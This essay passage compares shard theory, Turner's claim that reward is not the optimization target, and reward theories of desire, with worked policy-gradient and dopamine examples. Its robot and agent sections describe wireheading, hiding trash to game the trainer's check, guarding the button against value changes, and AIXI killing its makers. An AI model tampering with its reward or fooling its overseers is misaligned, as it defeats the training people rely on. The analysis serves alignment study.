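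This reply shows that heritable values can also be learned. It also means that heritability figures offer little support for shard theory, which Pope thinks rules out only extreme genetic determinism. The reply leaves much unexplained about how differences in simple circuits affect how people vote.

Miller also rejects the argument that genes can't specify a fear of death. He says the genome doesn't need to locate a finished concept in an adult brain, just as it doesn't need access to a finished heart to build one. Genetic variants that happen to produce better-adapted animals spread through the population. Jumping spiders, for example, have evolved extra eyes that help them detect predators behind them.

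Turner agrees that evolution made people afraid when death seems likely, but he doubts that genes can specify a circuit that is active only when a person thinks about death. A newborn can blink without having learned any concepts, but a child must learn what death is before she can fear it in the abstract. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has described how genes might influence reactions to learned concepts indirectly. Genes could specify a bodily sensation for part of the brain to predict, and the brain could learn which thoughts predict it. The genes would then not need to specify where in the brain those concepts are.

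Pope also argues that most of the brain must be learned because the genome contains only about three billion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. The genome's size doesn't establish this, because it limits how complicated the genetic instructions can be, not how many connections they can determine. A short computer program can print digits of pi for as long as it runs, and a short set of genetic instructions could likewise produce an enormous amount of orderly wiring.

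Some behaviour is harder for shard theory to explain than heritability is. Pregnancy hormones change a mammal's brain so that she cares for her first young as soon as they are born, before caring for them has brought her any reward. Rats that are short of salt develop an appetite for it and are drawn to cues that predict extremely salty water. Both facts fit inherited mechanisms better than a history of reward. They suggest that reward and prediction are not the only sources of motivation, though people may still learn other values in the way Pope and Turner describe.

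### How precise and how new is it?

Even sympathetic readers have asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number changes, and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. The definition leaves these questions open. It groups computations by the rewards that produced them, so a shard's boundary depends on which past rewards count as similar. The computations' aims don't determine the boundary either, because they may differ within a shard. Pope and Turner say that one part of someone's family shard may favour plans that make the family happy, while another favours plans that make their mother proud.

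A related worry is that the theory may amount to little more than the claim that the brain contains a trained network. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a value network that estimates who is likely to win from a given position. Like most neural networks, it probably learns patterns that matter only in certain positions. If every learned influence of this kind counts as a shard, finding shards would be unsurprising. The theory is more informative when it predicts that an influence will be strongest in the situations most like those in which rewards strengthened it. Researchers could test that prediction without knowing exactly where a shard ends.

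Other critics complain that most of what is true in shard theory was already known. Psychologists and neuroscientists had described minds as collections of competing parts, and many had described the brain as a predictor of its own inputs. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh described "options", small policies that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. Giving these ideas new names makes the earlier research harder to find. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they took much of their picture of the brain from Byrnes. They see their contribution as what they do with that picture, such as explaining biases and describing how shards interact when people reflect on their values.

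One of these precedents has also served as evidence for the theory. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, different brain regions send competing bids to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one control the muscles. One region may bid to track prey while another bids to flee from a predator. This resembles Pope and Turner's account of how shards compete, but it is not evidence that rewards created the competitors, because a lamprey could inherit separate systems for hunting and fleeing and still choose between them in this way.

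### Desire before or after learning

On the reward theory, the baby has a desire before her first sip of juice. If the signals from her tongue count as representing sweetness, the sugar circuit makes sweetness a reward for her as soon as the circuit works. She therefore has a standing desire for sweetness, even if nobody ever gives her juice.

The circuit produces a reward only when she is hungry, so it is not clear exactly what she desires. She might desire a sweet taste when she is hungry. If Schroeder is right that appetites serve unconscious desires about the state of the body, she might instead desire a healthy level of blood sugar. Either way, she has the desire before she has learned anything from reward.

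Pope and Turner think the baby has no values at this point, because babies have no recognizable values until they have the beginnings of a world model. On their account, the sugar circuit only helps to cause her later values, such as the juice shard that learning produces. Shard theory therefore uses the reward and the learning to explain why she has that value, whereas the reward theory holds that the sugar circuit realizes a desire, and uses that desire to explain why the sip is rewarding and why she learns from it.

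Some of this disagreement is about words. A reward theorist can accept every step of the juice story, but call the early reflex a habit and say that once the child expects juice to taste sweet, she wants it as a means to sweetness. Pope and Turner can accept that the newborn has a circuit that makes sugar rewarding without calling that circuit a value.

Everyday usage seems to favour Pope and Turner here. A toddler who crawls round the sofa to get her juice resembles Nora, who makes herself tea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of desire. A newborn whose sugar circuit has never been active has shown none of the usual signs of wanting something. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that a desire can exist without those signs.

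Suppose a doctor could switch off the sugar circuit in a four-year-old who loves juice, without affecting anything she has learned. On shard theory, she would still value juice, at least until further experience weakened the shard. On the reward theory, she would lose her intrinsic desire for sweetness at once, and if she kept reaching for juice, it could be out of a habit left over from when she had the desire. If the doctor instead erased everything she had learned and left the circuit alone, her desire would survive on the reward theory, but on shard theory she would no longer value juice. The two theories could agree about everything she did in either case. Knowing about her shards would help most in predicting what she will do this afternoon, but knowing about the sugar circuit would help more in predicting which new foods she will learn to seek.

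The theories come closer together once learning can add new intrinsic desires. Juice regularly comes just before sweetness, so the pairing might make juice itself rewarding to the infant. On the reward theory, she would then have learned to desire juice for its own sake, much as Pope and Turner say. But the desire would lie in the connection between her representation of juice and her reward system, while for Pope and Turner the value would lie in juice's influence on her decisions. A child could have either without the other. She might find juice rewarding but never look for it, or keep looking for it after it had stopped reinforcing anything she did. Pope and Turner leave learned rewards out of their essay, so they don't say how often the two go together.

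The two theories would still differ over where a child's first intrinsic desire comes from. Pairing can make juice rewarding only if something else, such as sweetness, is already rewarding, so on the reward theory, learning from reward can't produce that first desire. On shard theory, it produces her first values and many of the later ones.

Pope and Turner's argument about the genome also raises a problem for the reward theory. For Juan to desire approval intrinsically, his learned concept of approval must affect his reward system, and if genes can't specify where that concept will form, they can't make the connection directly. Pope and Turner discuss a similar problem, in which someone sends a text while drunk and is later embarrassed. The embarrassment seems to act as a punishment, but no inherited circuit could recognize an embarrassing text, and they say they don't really understand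 how the brain produces the penalty. Pairing might explain both cases. If so, an adult's earlier values help determine what rewards and punishes them, which then shapes their later values.

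## A robot rewarded for putting away trash

Pope and Turner think the infant comes to want juice, rather than the reward that follows it, because credit assignment strengthens only the computations that led to the drink. Nobody can check this step by step in a baby's brain. Turner makes the same claim about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and anyone can work through the steps for a simple enough machine on a calculator. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a trash can.

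### Three steps of training

Turner's argument concerns *policy gradient* algorithms, which adjust a policy directly, in whatever direction makes better-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the robot's policy has only a few inputs, each of which is 1 when active and 0 when silent, and that each input has a weight. The robot adds up the weights of its active inputs, and the total determines p, the probability that it grabs what is in front of it:

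p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher totals give higher probabilities. After the robot grabs, the algorithm changes each weight by

Δw = α(R − b)(1 − p)x

Δw is the change in an input's weight, and x is that input's value, 1 or 0. R is the reward, which is 1 if the trainer presses the button and 0 if she doesn't. The baseline b is a typical reward, so R − b is positive when the result was better than usual. The learning rate α scales the change. The factor (1 − p)x measures how fast the logarithm of p rises as the weight rises. It keeps the change small when the robot was already almost certain to grab.

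Let the two inputs be "trash in view" and "blue wall", since some of the trash is in a blue room. Both weights start at 0, α is 2, b is 0.5, and the robot happens to grab every time.

| Step | Active inputs | R | p before the update | Change | Weights afterwards (trash, wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trash and wall | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 to each | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | trash | 1 | 0.62 | +0.38 to trash | 0.88, 0.50 |
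| 3 | wall | 0 | 0.62 | −0.38 to wall | 0.88, 0.12 |

In the first step, both inputs were active when the robot grabbed, so the wall got as much credit as the trash. Their weights became different only because the robot later saw each without the other. It now grabs with a probability of about 0.71 when it sees trash alone and 0.53 when it sees the blue wall alone. If the trainer had worked only in the blue room, with trash always in view, the two weights would have stayed equal no matter how often she pressed the button.

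Suppose the robot also has a third input, "I am being rewarded". Reward appears in the formula only as R, which affects the size and direction of the change but does not make any input active. If the third input is inactive whenever the robot grabs, its x is 0 and its weight stays at 0. But if the robot expects the press, so that this input is active in the first two steps, its weight grows exactly as the trash input's does. Both weights end at about 0.77, and either input alone makes the robot grab with a probability of 0.68.

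Even then, the robot would not want reward, because its expectation of reward would only be another cue for grabbing. To pursue reward, it would need an input that indicates whether each possible action will lead to a button press. Any weight this input gained from grabbing trash would then also favour pressing the button. A simple policy probably wouldn't have such an input, though a more capable one might.

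### Why the robot would leave the button alone

By Turner's definition, the robot would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose to get the button pressed without tidying rather than tidy without getting it pressed. He expects it wouldn't, because its rewards have strengthened computations about trash. When it later learns what the button does, it can consider pressing it and foresee that doing so would make it press the button more in future. But its training hasn't made it count that result in favour of pressing.

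Some readers ask why the robot wouldn't think about reward from the start, so that training strengthened those thoughts. Turner replies by asking why it wouldn't think about the wall being blue. This is a fair reply for the robot in the calculation, whose early thoughts could be about anything, though Turner has since accepted that language models may already think about reward when their reinforcement learning begins. But the reply is incomplete. The wall input lost most of its weight when the robot grabbed and got no reward. An accurate expectation of reward would never lose weight this way, because it would be active only when a press was coming. If both inputs were active early on, further training would weaken the wall's influence but not the expectation's.

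Turner adds that a more intelligent robot would avoid the button for the same reason that a child's juice shard would weigh against having a wire put in her brain. The robot would foresee that pressing the button would make it care about presses and stop putting trash away. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, and Turner thinks it explains why people don't usually seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, can see that she would stop looking after them if she did. Pope notes that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, so guarding the button wouldn't necessarily mean that it wants reward.

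Turner expects intelligent trained agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as people do. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they really needed the calories.

The argument about foresight doesn't apply to the robot in the calculation, which can't foresee its future. Suppose the robot can also press the button, has a separate weight for doing so when the button is in view, and presses it twice by accident. With the same numbers as before, the weight goes from 0 to 0.50 to 0.88, and the probability of pressing rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Turner's answer is to keep the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, much as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. This is sensible advice, but in giving it Turner concedes that what the robot ends up valuing depends on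 what it happens to try first.

### Wireheading without wanting reward

Pressing the button would be *wireheading*, in which an agent gets reward by manipulating its reward signal, or whatever measures it, instead of doing what the reward is for. The name alludes to a wire in the brain's reward circuitry. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contrasts wireheading with exploiting a measurement that works as designed but captures the designer's aims badly. A robot would be gaming the specification in this way if it hid trash under the sofa, where the trainer won't look. The trainer could fix that by looking under the sofa, but to prevent wireheading she would have to keep the robot from controlling the button.

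Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when the equivalent of the button is within reach from the start. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, in a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They were rewarded for reaching the goal, and got extra reward for relieving three artificial needs, which were for new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

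The agents did not prefer easy reward to the task, because using the reset alone earned less than they could get by reaching the goal. The reward for relief is the fall in what Metoyer calls the drive, the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If a need grows, the agent loses reward, and it can only win the same amount back by relieving the need. Relief therefore adds up to at most 0.75, however often the agent uses the reset. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 sampled layouts of the key-and-door task and found that each had a route to the goal that earned more than this in total. The best routes used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal.

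The trained agents' choices stayed close to random, and they missed most of the available reward, so they were not reward optimizers. Easy access to the reward signal had disrupted their training without making them seek reward. In one comparison, agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs learned it in only 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored learning in every run. These results support Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach early in training, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can foresee what the button would do.

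### What textbooks and theorems imply

Many researchers describe reinforcement learning in the way Turner rejects. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which says that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The paper also discusses the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of some reward. This is a claim about how people can express goals, so someone could accept it and still doubt that a trained policy has the goal its designer expressed. The paper reports that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes can be compared, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

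In Turner's view, reward in training isn't a measure of how good an outcome is. For example, if the trainer presses the button every time and the baseline rises to 1, R − b in the update formula is 0 and the weights stop changing, even though a tidy room is as good as it ever was. Engineers also often add small rewards for progress, such as moving towards the trash can, without thinking that the movement matters for its own sake. Designers may still choose rewards to match what they care about, but a reward's effect on the robot depends on the algorithm, not on their intentions.

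Part of the dispute comes from confusing the algorithm with the policy it produces. A policy gradient algorithm adjusts weights in the direction of higher expected reward, but the resulting policy doesn't necessarily choose actions for the sake of reward. Turner recalls disagreeing with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio presented trained agents as reward maximizers. A reader suggested that Bengio might only have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant that the policies themselves maximize reward.

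Convergence theorems seem to connect the two, because they give conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the policy with the highest possible reward. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world is 20 steps away and would bring a reward of 1,000, and the discount factor is 0.9. The drug is now worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122, so an agent with the optimal policy will walk past a pizza worth 10 to get it. Turner replies that real learners don't meet the theorems' conditions. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, and people's brains don't force them to try every drug.

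Critics point out that some people do travel for drugs. A more serious problem is that a learner can find out about a source of reward without trying it. The robot could work out what the button does by watching the trainer. Turner is right that the theorems don't guarantee that the robot will want to press the button, but it might still want to even if it has never pressed it.

Others appeal to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable model of its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. He denies that we can learn much about real machines from this, because AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and he knows of no trained system that approaches AIXI as it improves. That seems right, since the dispute is about whether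 training produces an agent like AIXI, which AIXI's definition can't settle.

### Selection for high reward

A more direct argument is that training selects policies that get a lot of reward, so it should select policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people do not generally aim at that. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot is rewarded only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as much as getting reward.

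This reply depends on the trainer making no mistakes. Suppose she sometimes presses the button when the robot has hidden the trash under the sofa. A policy of doing whatever gets the button pressed will then earn more reward than a policy of putting trash in the can, and training will tend to favour it. But a policy of getting trash out of her sight will also earn more, and it involves no interest in the button. So one kind of mistake is stronger evidence that the robot won't learn the intended goal than that it will learn to seek reward. If she makes many kinds of mistake, though, few simple goals will fit all of them as well as the goal of getting reward.

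Varied tasks could have a similar effect. Turner himself noted in 2022 that if an agent learns many tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, thoughts about reward might gain strength from all of them, while each task's own skills gain strength only from that task. The update formula gives this result for a robot that learns five chores, each with its own cue, if the expectation of reward is active in all of them. After one rewarded attempt at each chore, with the same numbers as before, the expectation has a weight of 1.60, and the cues have weights of 0.50, 0.38, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.20. Each cue gains less than the one before because the expectation has already made the robot more likely to do the new chore, which makes the update smaller.

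*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, gives a fuller mathematical model of this effect. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice. With a single task, reasoning about reward can take over if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. With many tasks, practice on one also helps with others. In the simulations, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over.

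The simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. They also treat the two sets of skills as unrelated, which *Physics of RL* says is probably unrealistic. A commenter objected that if an agent needs the ordinary skills anyway, thinking about reward may just add extra work. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on a trained system. The model suggests that Turner's comparison with blue walls is least convincing for agents with very varied training, since few of their tasks would involve a blue wall but all would involve reward.

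The starting point matters in simpler models too. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, strategies that a learner tries early can gain a lead that grows with further training. So whether the robot comes to think about reward may depend heavily on what it could already think about when training began.

### Agents that plan

In September 2023, Turner added a note to his essay limiting its scope to *model-free* policy gradient algorithms, which strengthen or weaken an agent's tendencies to act but don't plan with a model of the world. *Model-based* agents predict the results of possible actions and use those predictions to choose between them. Several critics think this limit excludes the agents that matter most, including people.

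Suppose the robot predicts how many button presses each plan will bring and picks the plan with the most. If it predicts 1 press for tidying the room and 50 for sitting on the button, it will sit on the button, even if it has never touched the button before. This robot is a reward optimizer, and Turner's argument from its past training doesn't rule out this behavior. A second robot might plan just as well but score each plan by how much trash ends up in the can, so it would tidy the room.

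So we can't tell what an agent is after just from the fact that it plans. A commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguishes an agent's foresight from whether it treats the grading of its actions as part of the world it can change. AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, has a lot of foresight. Critics reasonably say that it optimizes reward, since it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and searches for moves that are likely to win. But its model of the world contains only the board and the stones, so it can't consider tampering with the computer that records the result. It seeks outcomes that its unaltered reward function would score highly, whereas Turner's reward optimizer would also be willing to get the score without the outcome.

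Critics also have an example that stays within Turner's limits. A network chooses between two levers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If the network has no memory, a policy gradient algorithm can teach it to pull the left lever, and it will keep pulling left after training ends, even if the rewards are swapped. Suppose instead that the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as an input, and trains on many rounds in which the rewarded lever changes. After a swap, it will pull the wrong lever a few times, get no reward, and switch, even though its weights are no longer changing. A model-free algorithm has then produced a policy that follows the reward when it moves.

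This example refutes any general claim that model-free training can't produce agents that track reward. It is less clear whether the network would choose reward over its task, because pulling the rewarded lever is its only task. Suppose the experimenters added a third lever that gave no reward but wrote a 1 in the record of past rewards. The network might well keep pulling it, which could mean that the number was its goal or that it had learned to rely on the number as a sign of the right lever.

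People plan with detailed models, yet many say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them endlessly rewarding experiences. One critic with a background in dopamine research argues that people do optimize reward, but badly. The critic says that a person considering the machine imagines the family she would leave behind, and this one vivid thought outweighs all the pleasures she would have inside. The critic infers that more rational people would be more willing to enter. But the person feels distress about her family now, and presumably would not feel it in the machine. If that distress determines her choice, she is following values she has already learned rather than the amount of reward she would receive. This explanation is close to Turner's own account.

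Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's essay in a review, withdrew his endorsement and later restored it. He still thinks the essay is right that nobody can assume by definition that a trained system will optimize reward. But he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and regrets that his review might have given readers the opposite impression. The arguments on both sides support a view close to his.

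### The thing rewarded and the signal

On the reward theory of desire, as on Turner's view, an agent need not want reward itself. Juan, the dancer, desires his partner's approval, not the learning signal that representing it helps to produce. He can want approval without knowing that he has a reward system. If a surgeon stimulated that system with an electrode, Juan would get the signal but still lack the approval he wanted.

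Both accounts also allow for exceptions. Pope and Turner include hedonic shards. On the reward theory, someone who had learned some neuroscience could desire the activity of her own reward system, but only if representing that activity helped to produce a learning signal.

The reward theory is less reassuring than Turner about what an agent will do. It implies that Juan wants approval rather than stimulation. But if he once switched on the electrode by accident, the signal would strengthen the movement that did it, just as two accidental presses strengthened the robot's tendency to press. He could become compulsive about something he had never intrinsically desired.

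The two accounts may also disagree about whether the robot wants the trash in the can. Trash clearly influences the robot's choices, which is what matters to Turner. But the reward theory would require the robot's own representation of the trash to produce the learning signal, and here the trainer sees the trash and presses the button. If she fell asleep, the robot could recognize a full can all day without producing any signal. A robot with its own trash detector connected to its learning algorithm would be a better candidate for desire. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that a machine with desires seems much less strange once we define desire by reward and learning signals rather than by behaviour or feeling.

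### Reward as evidence

Turner and the reward theorists deny that agents must want reward, but neither gives reward any role in helping an agent learn what is worth wanting. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that it has one. He starts with a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. It should be simple enough for innate signals to supply, but also be what people are ultimately trying to get.

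If reward is just the innate signals from things like food, sex and injury, then science and love are worth pursuing only as means to more of those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. If reward is the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, it is hard to explain how people learned these goals, since learning seems to need a target from the start. De Font-Reaulx therefore separates reward signals from what people try to achieve, which he calls *basic value*. The signals are evidence of how much basic value something has. He compares them to signals from the retina, which people use as evidence to judge how far away an object is, though the judgment is about the object and not the signals.

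In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ determines how much basic value each action and result has. The agent can't observe θ, so it keeps a probability for each possible θ, updates these probabilities when a signal arrives, and chooses the actions with the most expected basic value. Suppose the robot gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that tidying has high basic value. If the hypothesis is true, a press follows tidying 90% of the time, and if it is false, only 30% of the time. After one press, the probability of the hypothesis is

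(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the robot presses the button itself. The signal would arrive whether or not tidying had high basic value, so the probability stays at 0.5, and the robot has no reason to think it has gained any basic value. De Font-Reaulx considers a signal that an agent produces itself misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that people can discount once they know how it works.

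This explanation of why agents resist wireheading differs from Turner's. His intelligent robot avoids the button because pressing it would change what it does later, so it would lose that reason if a single press left its future behaviour the same. An evidentialist robot would still see no point in pressing. An evidentialist agent can also ignore a false signal if it knows where the signal comes from, whereas a policy gradient algorithm updates on R regardless of what the robot knows about R's source.

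An earlier post about AI alignment, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, similarly proposes that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about a person's own values. Someone who feels disgust at escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, may reason that she would feel the same about any insect in her mouth. The disgust is then weak evidence that the dish is bad by her own standards, and she can partly discount it. This seems to describe fairly how people sometimes overcome disgust. The proposal is harder to apply to someone who has lost all her natural reward signals and can program new ones. She could make herself feel excited about solving problems again, but the excitement would only reflect what she already believed about its value.

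Drug addiction is a problem for evidentialism, because many addicts know why they crave a drug and still crave it. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a rational agent wouldn't wirehead, so he could say that addiction bypasses reflection. He notes that people regard compulsive phone scrolling as pathological and can resist it when they reflect. But if addiction does bypass reflection, the part of the brain that learns from the drug is treating a false signal as genuine, and evidentialism explains people's resistance only to the extent that reflection controls what they do.

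Another difficulty is that it is unclear what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness and whose behavior we can fully explain even if nothing in the world is holy. He leaves open whether anything in the world makes an agent's estimates of basic value accurate. But he also says that if the true target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, ordinary reinforcement learning will never converge on the target. That claim seems to require some fact about what the target is.

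He could answer that the agent's own assumptions supply the standard, as when Kurt could recognize that a drug-induced feeling was no evidence of holiness. But then resistance to wireheading depends on which assumptions an agent starts with. A robot that started by assuming that presses themselves have basic value would have reason to sit on the button. The trainer could not correct it just by rewarding tidying, because the press and the tidy room would then always occur together, as the trash and the blue wall did in the first step of training.

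Evidentialism also conflicts with the reward theory's account of intrinsic desire. De Font-Reaulx denies that anything has terminal or instrumental value outright, because every motivation tracks the same expected basic value. On his view, the infant's sugar circuit would give her evidence that sweet things are valuable, whereas on the reward theory it makes her desire sweetness for its own sake. He gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. A reward theorist could say that her desire for sweetness is as strong as ever but now competes with a desire to be healthy. If the first bite still produces as large a learning signal after she reads the label, and her expectations of the taste haven't changed, then the label has probably given her a reason to resist the doughnut without changing what rewards her.

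## Monkeys expecting juice

Neuroscientists can record a learning signal much like the one that might follow the first bite of a doughnut, most famously in monkeys drinking juice. During training, the signal moves from the juice to whatever reliably comes before it. The reward theory ties desire to this signal, so when the signal moves, it becomes harder to say which part of the monkey makes it true that the monkey wants juice.

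### From the juice to the light

Pober describes an experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992. When a light blinked, monkeys could press either of two levers. Only the left lever brought apple juice. At first the monkeys pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and their dopamine neurons fired faster when the juice came. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the neurons fired faster after the light instead of the juice.

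The early bursts came when the monkeys received the juice, slightly before they drank it. According to Pober, this was because they had tasted juice before, so the sight of it already predicted the taste.

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out that this activity closely matched the error in an algorithm called temporal difference learning. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments followed this pattern. They fired faster after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, slowed down when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived.

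The algorithm computes an error at each moment:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the error and r is the reward that arrives. V(now) is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from its current situation, V(next) is its estimate for the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the juice brings a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1, so that a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. The monkey can't tell when the light will blink, so its expectation beforehand stays at 0. When the light blinks, its expectation jumps to V, the value it has learned for the light, so the error is V. When the juice comes, the error is 1 − V, and V rises by half that amount.

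| Trial | V before the trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The reward from the juice is 1 on every trial, but by the third trial the monkey already expects three quarters of it, so most of the signal comes at the light. If the experimenters withheld the juice on the fourth trial, the error would be −0.875 at the time the juice was due.

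Recordings alone can't establish that dopamine causes learning. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that used *blocking*, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats. When an experimenter adds a second cue after a rat has fully learned that the first predicts food, the rat learns little about the second cue. The algorithm explains this because the first cue has already brought the error to zero. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

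### What dopamine signals

Kent Berridge thinks dopamine instead gives things *incentive salience*, which makes an animal want them whether or not it likes them. Tan describes a 1991 experiment in which Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated part of the hypothalamus in rats. The rats ate, but they did not lick their paws or rhythmically stick out their tongues, as rats do when they enjoy a taste. On Berridge's account, the burst at the light would make the light and the lever attractive at that moment, rather than correct an estimate for next time.

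Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, objects that incentive salience covers only approach behaviour and conflicts with the evidence that dopamine contributes to learning. He thinks the idea arose before researchers had separated an early, attention-related part of the dopamine response from the rest. But the incentive salience and learning accounts could both be true, because the same burst of dopamine could draw the monkey to the lever now and change what it expects later.

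Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, called ANCCR, in 2022. In the prediction-error account, the monkey learns how likely juice is given the light, whereas in ANCCR it learns backwards from the juice by registering how often the light came first. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes ANCCR as a model in which dopamine conveys a causal association between events rather than a prediction error.

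Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Jeong, have since reported new evidence for learning backwards in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to associate a short tone with sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the 60-second wait needed about 94 pairings before they began licking in anticipation, and those with the 600-second wait needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 36 pairings with the shorter wait and 4 with the longer one. Waits of 30 and 300 seconds produced a similar tenfold difference.

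In the worked example, each pairing removes half the remaining error however long the monkey waits for the next one. Temporal difference learning could account for the result if mice with longer waits had a higher learning rate, but the standard algorithm doesn't explain why the rate should be proportional to the wait, and the retrospective model does. The result is strong evidence against the assumption that more pairings in an hour mean more learning. It is weaker evidence against the idea that dopamine reflects expected reward, because the response to the tone still developed with training, before the mice changed their behaviour.

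Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to decide between the two accounts. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a reward, extra rewards without the cue weaken its response to the cue. They found that the extra rewards weakened the response less if a different cue came before them. This is hard to explain if the animal only registers the proportion of rewards that the original cue preceded, because both kinds of extra reward lower it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent. Rewards that follow either cue would then still support the link between the original cue and the reward. The reply is reasonable, but it needs independent evidence that the animals did treat the cues as equivalent.

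Other findings fit neither side well. Dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* that learning depends on how much information a cue provides about when the reward will come. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either substantially improve the temporal difference framework or abandon it.

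Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward, and this is the finding that matters most for theories of desire. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) make a related point in their title, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. If the same signal helps an animal learn that a tone comes before a light, helping to produce a learning signal is not enough to make something a reward. Otherwise the animal would desire every neutral event it learned about. Reward theorists would have to specify which learning signals make something a reward.

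They can do this without settling the anatomy, because their definition of the reward system leaves it open. Pober sets the neural details aside until neuroscientists settle whether the structures that Schroeder identified compute reward. He also says he knows of nobody who has challenged the idea that the brain predicts reward. That now looks optimistic, since Jeong's model replaces the prediction error with a different kind of learning. Even so, an animal that licks at a tone must have learned something about what follows the tone, and most of the argument about desire depends only on that.

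### Three places for the desire

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the monkey's desire for juice is the lasting organization that makes juice count as a reward. This desire, like Juan's desire for approval, remains even when the monkey fully expects the juice and the signal has gone. Schultz similarly counts anything that can produce learning as a reward, even when it isn't producing any.

The moving signal makes this harder to state. On the third trial, representing the light produces an error of 0.75, while representing the juice produces 0.25. If the monkey desired whatever contributed to the signal, it would seem to want the light more than the juice. Arpaly and Schroeder can avoid this conclusion because the reward system computes two quantities, the reward the animal is receiving and the reward it expects next. They tie desire to received reward, and the light changes only the expected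 reward.

Pober's revised theory instead ties desire to expected reward, so that to desire juice is to have a reward system that expects juice to be rewarding. The desire is a standing state, as it is for Arpaly and Schroeder, but it consists in responding to signs of juice. The monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to the light because the light predicts juice. The object of the desire is still the juice, since that is what the light predicts.

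In shard theory, the circuits through which the light leads the monkey to press the left lever count as values. Pope and Turner define values by their influence on decisions, so these circuits would count even if they no longer affected any learning signal. Researchers can also look for such influences in artificial networks, and have found channels that track the goal in a network trained to solve mazes.

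A trained monkey has all three, so its ordinary behaviour can't show which of them is the desire. The three don't coincide before training or when the reward changes.

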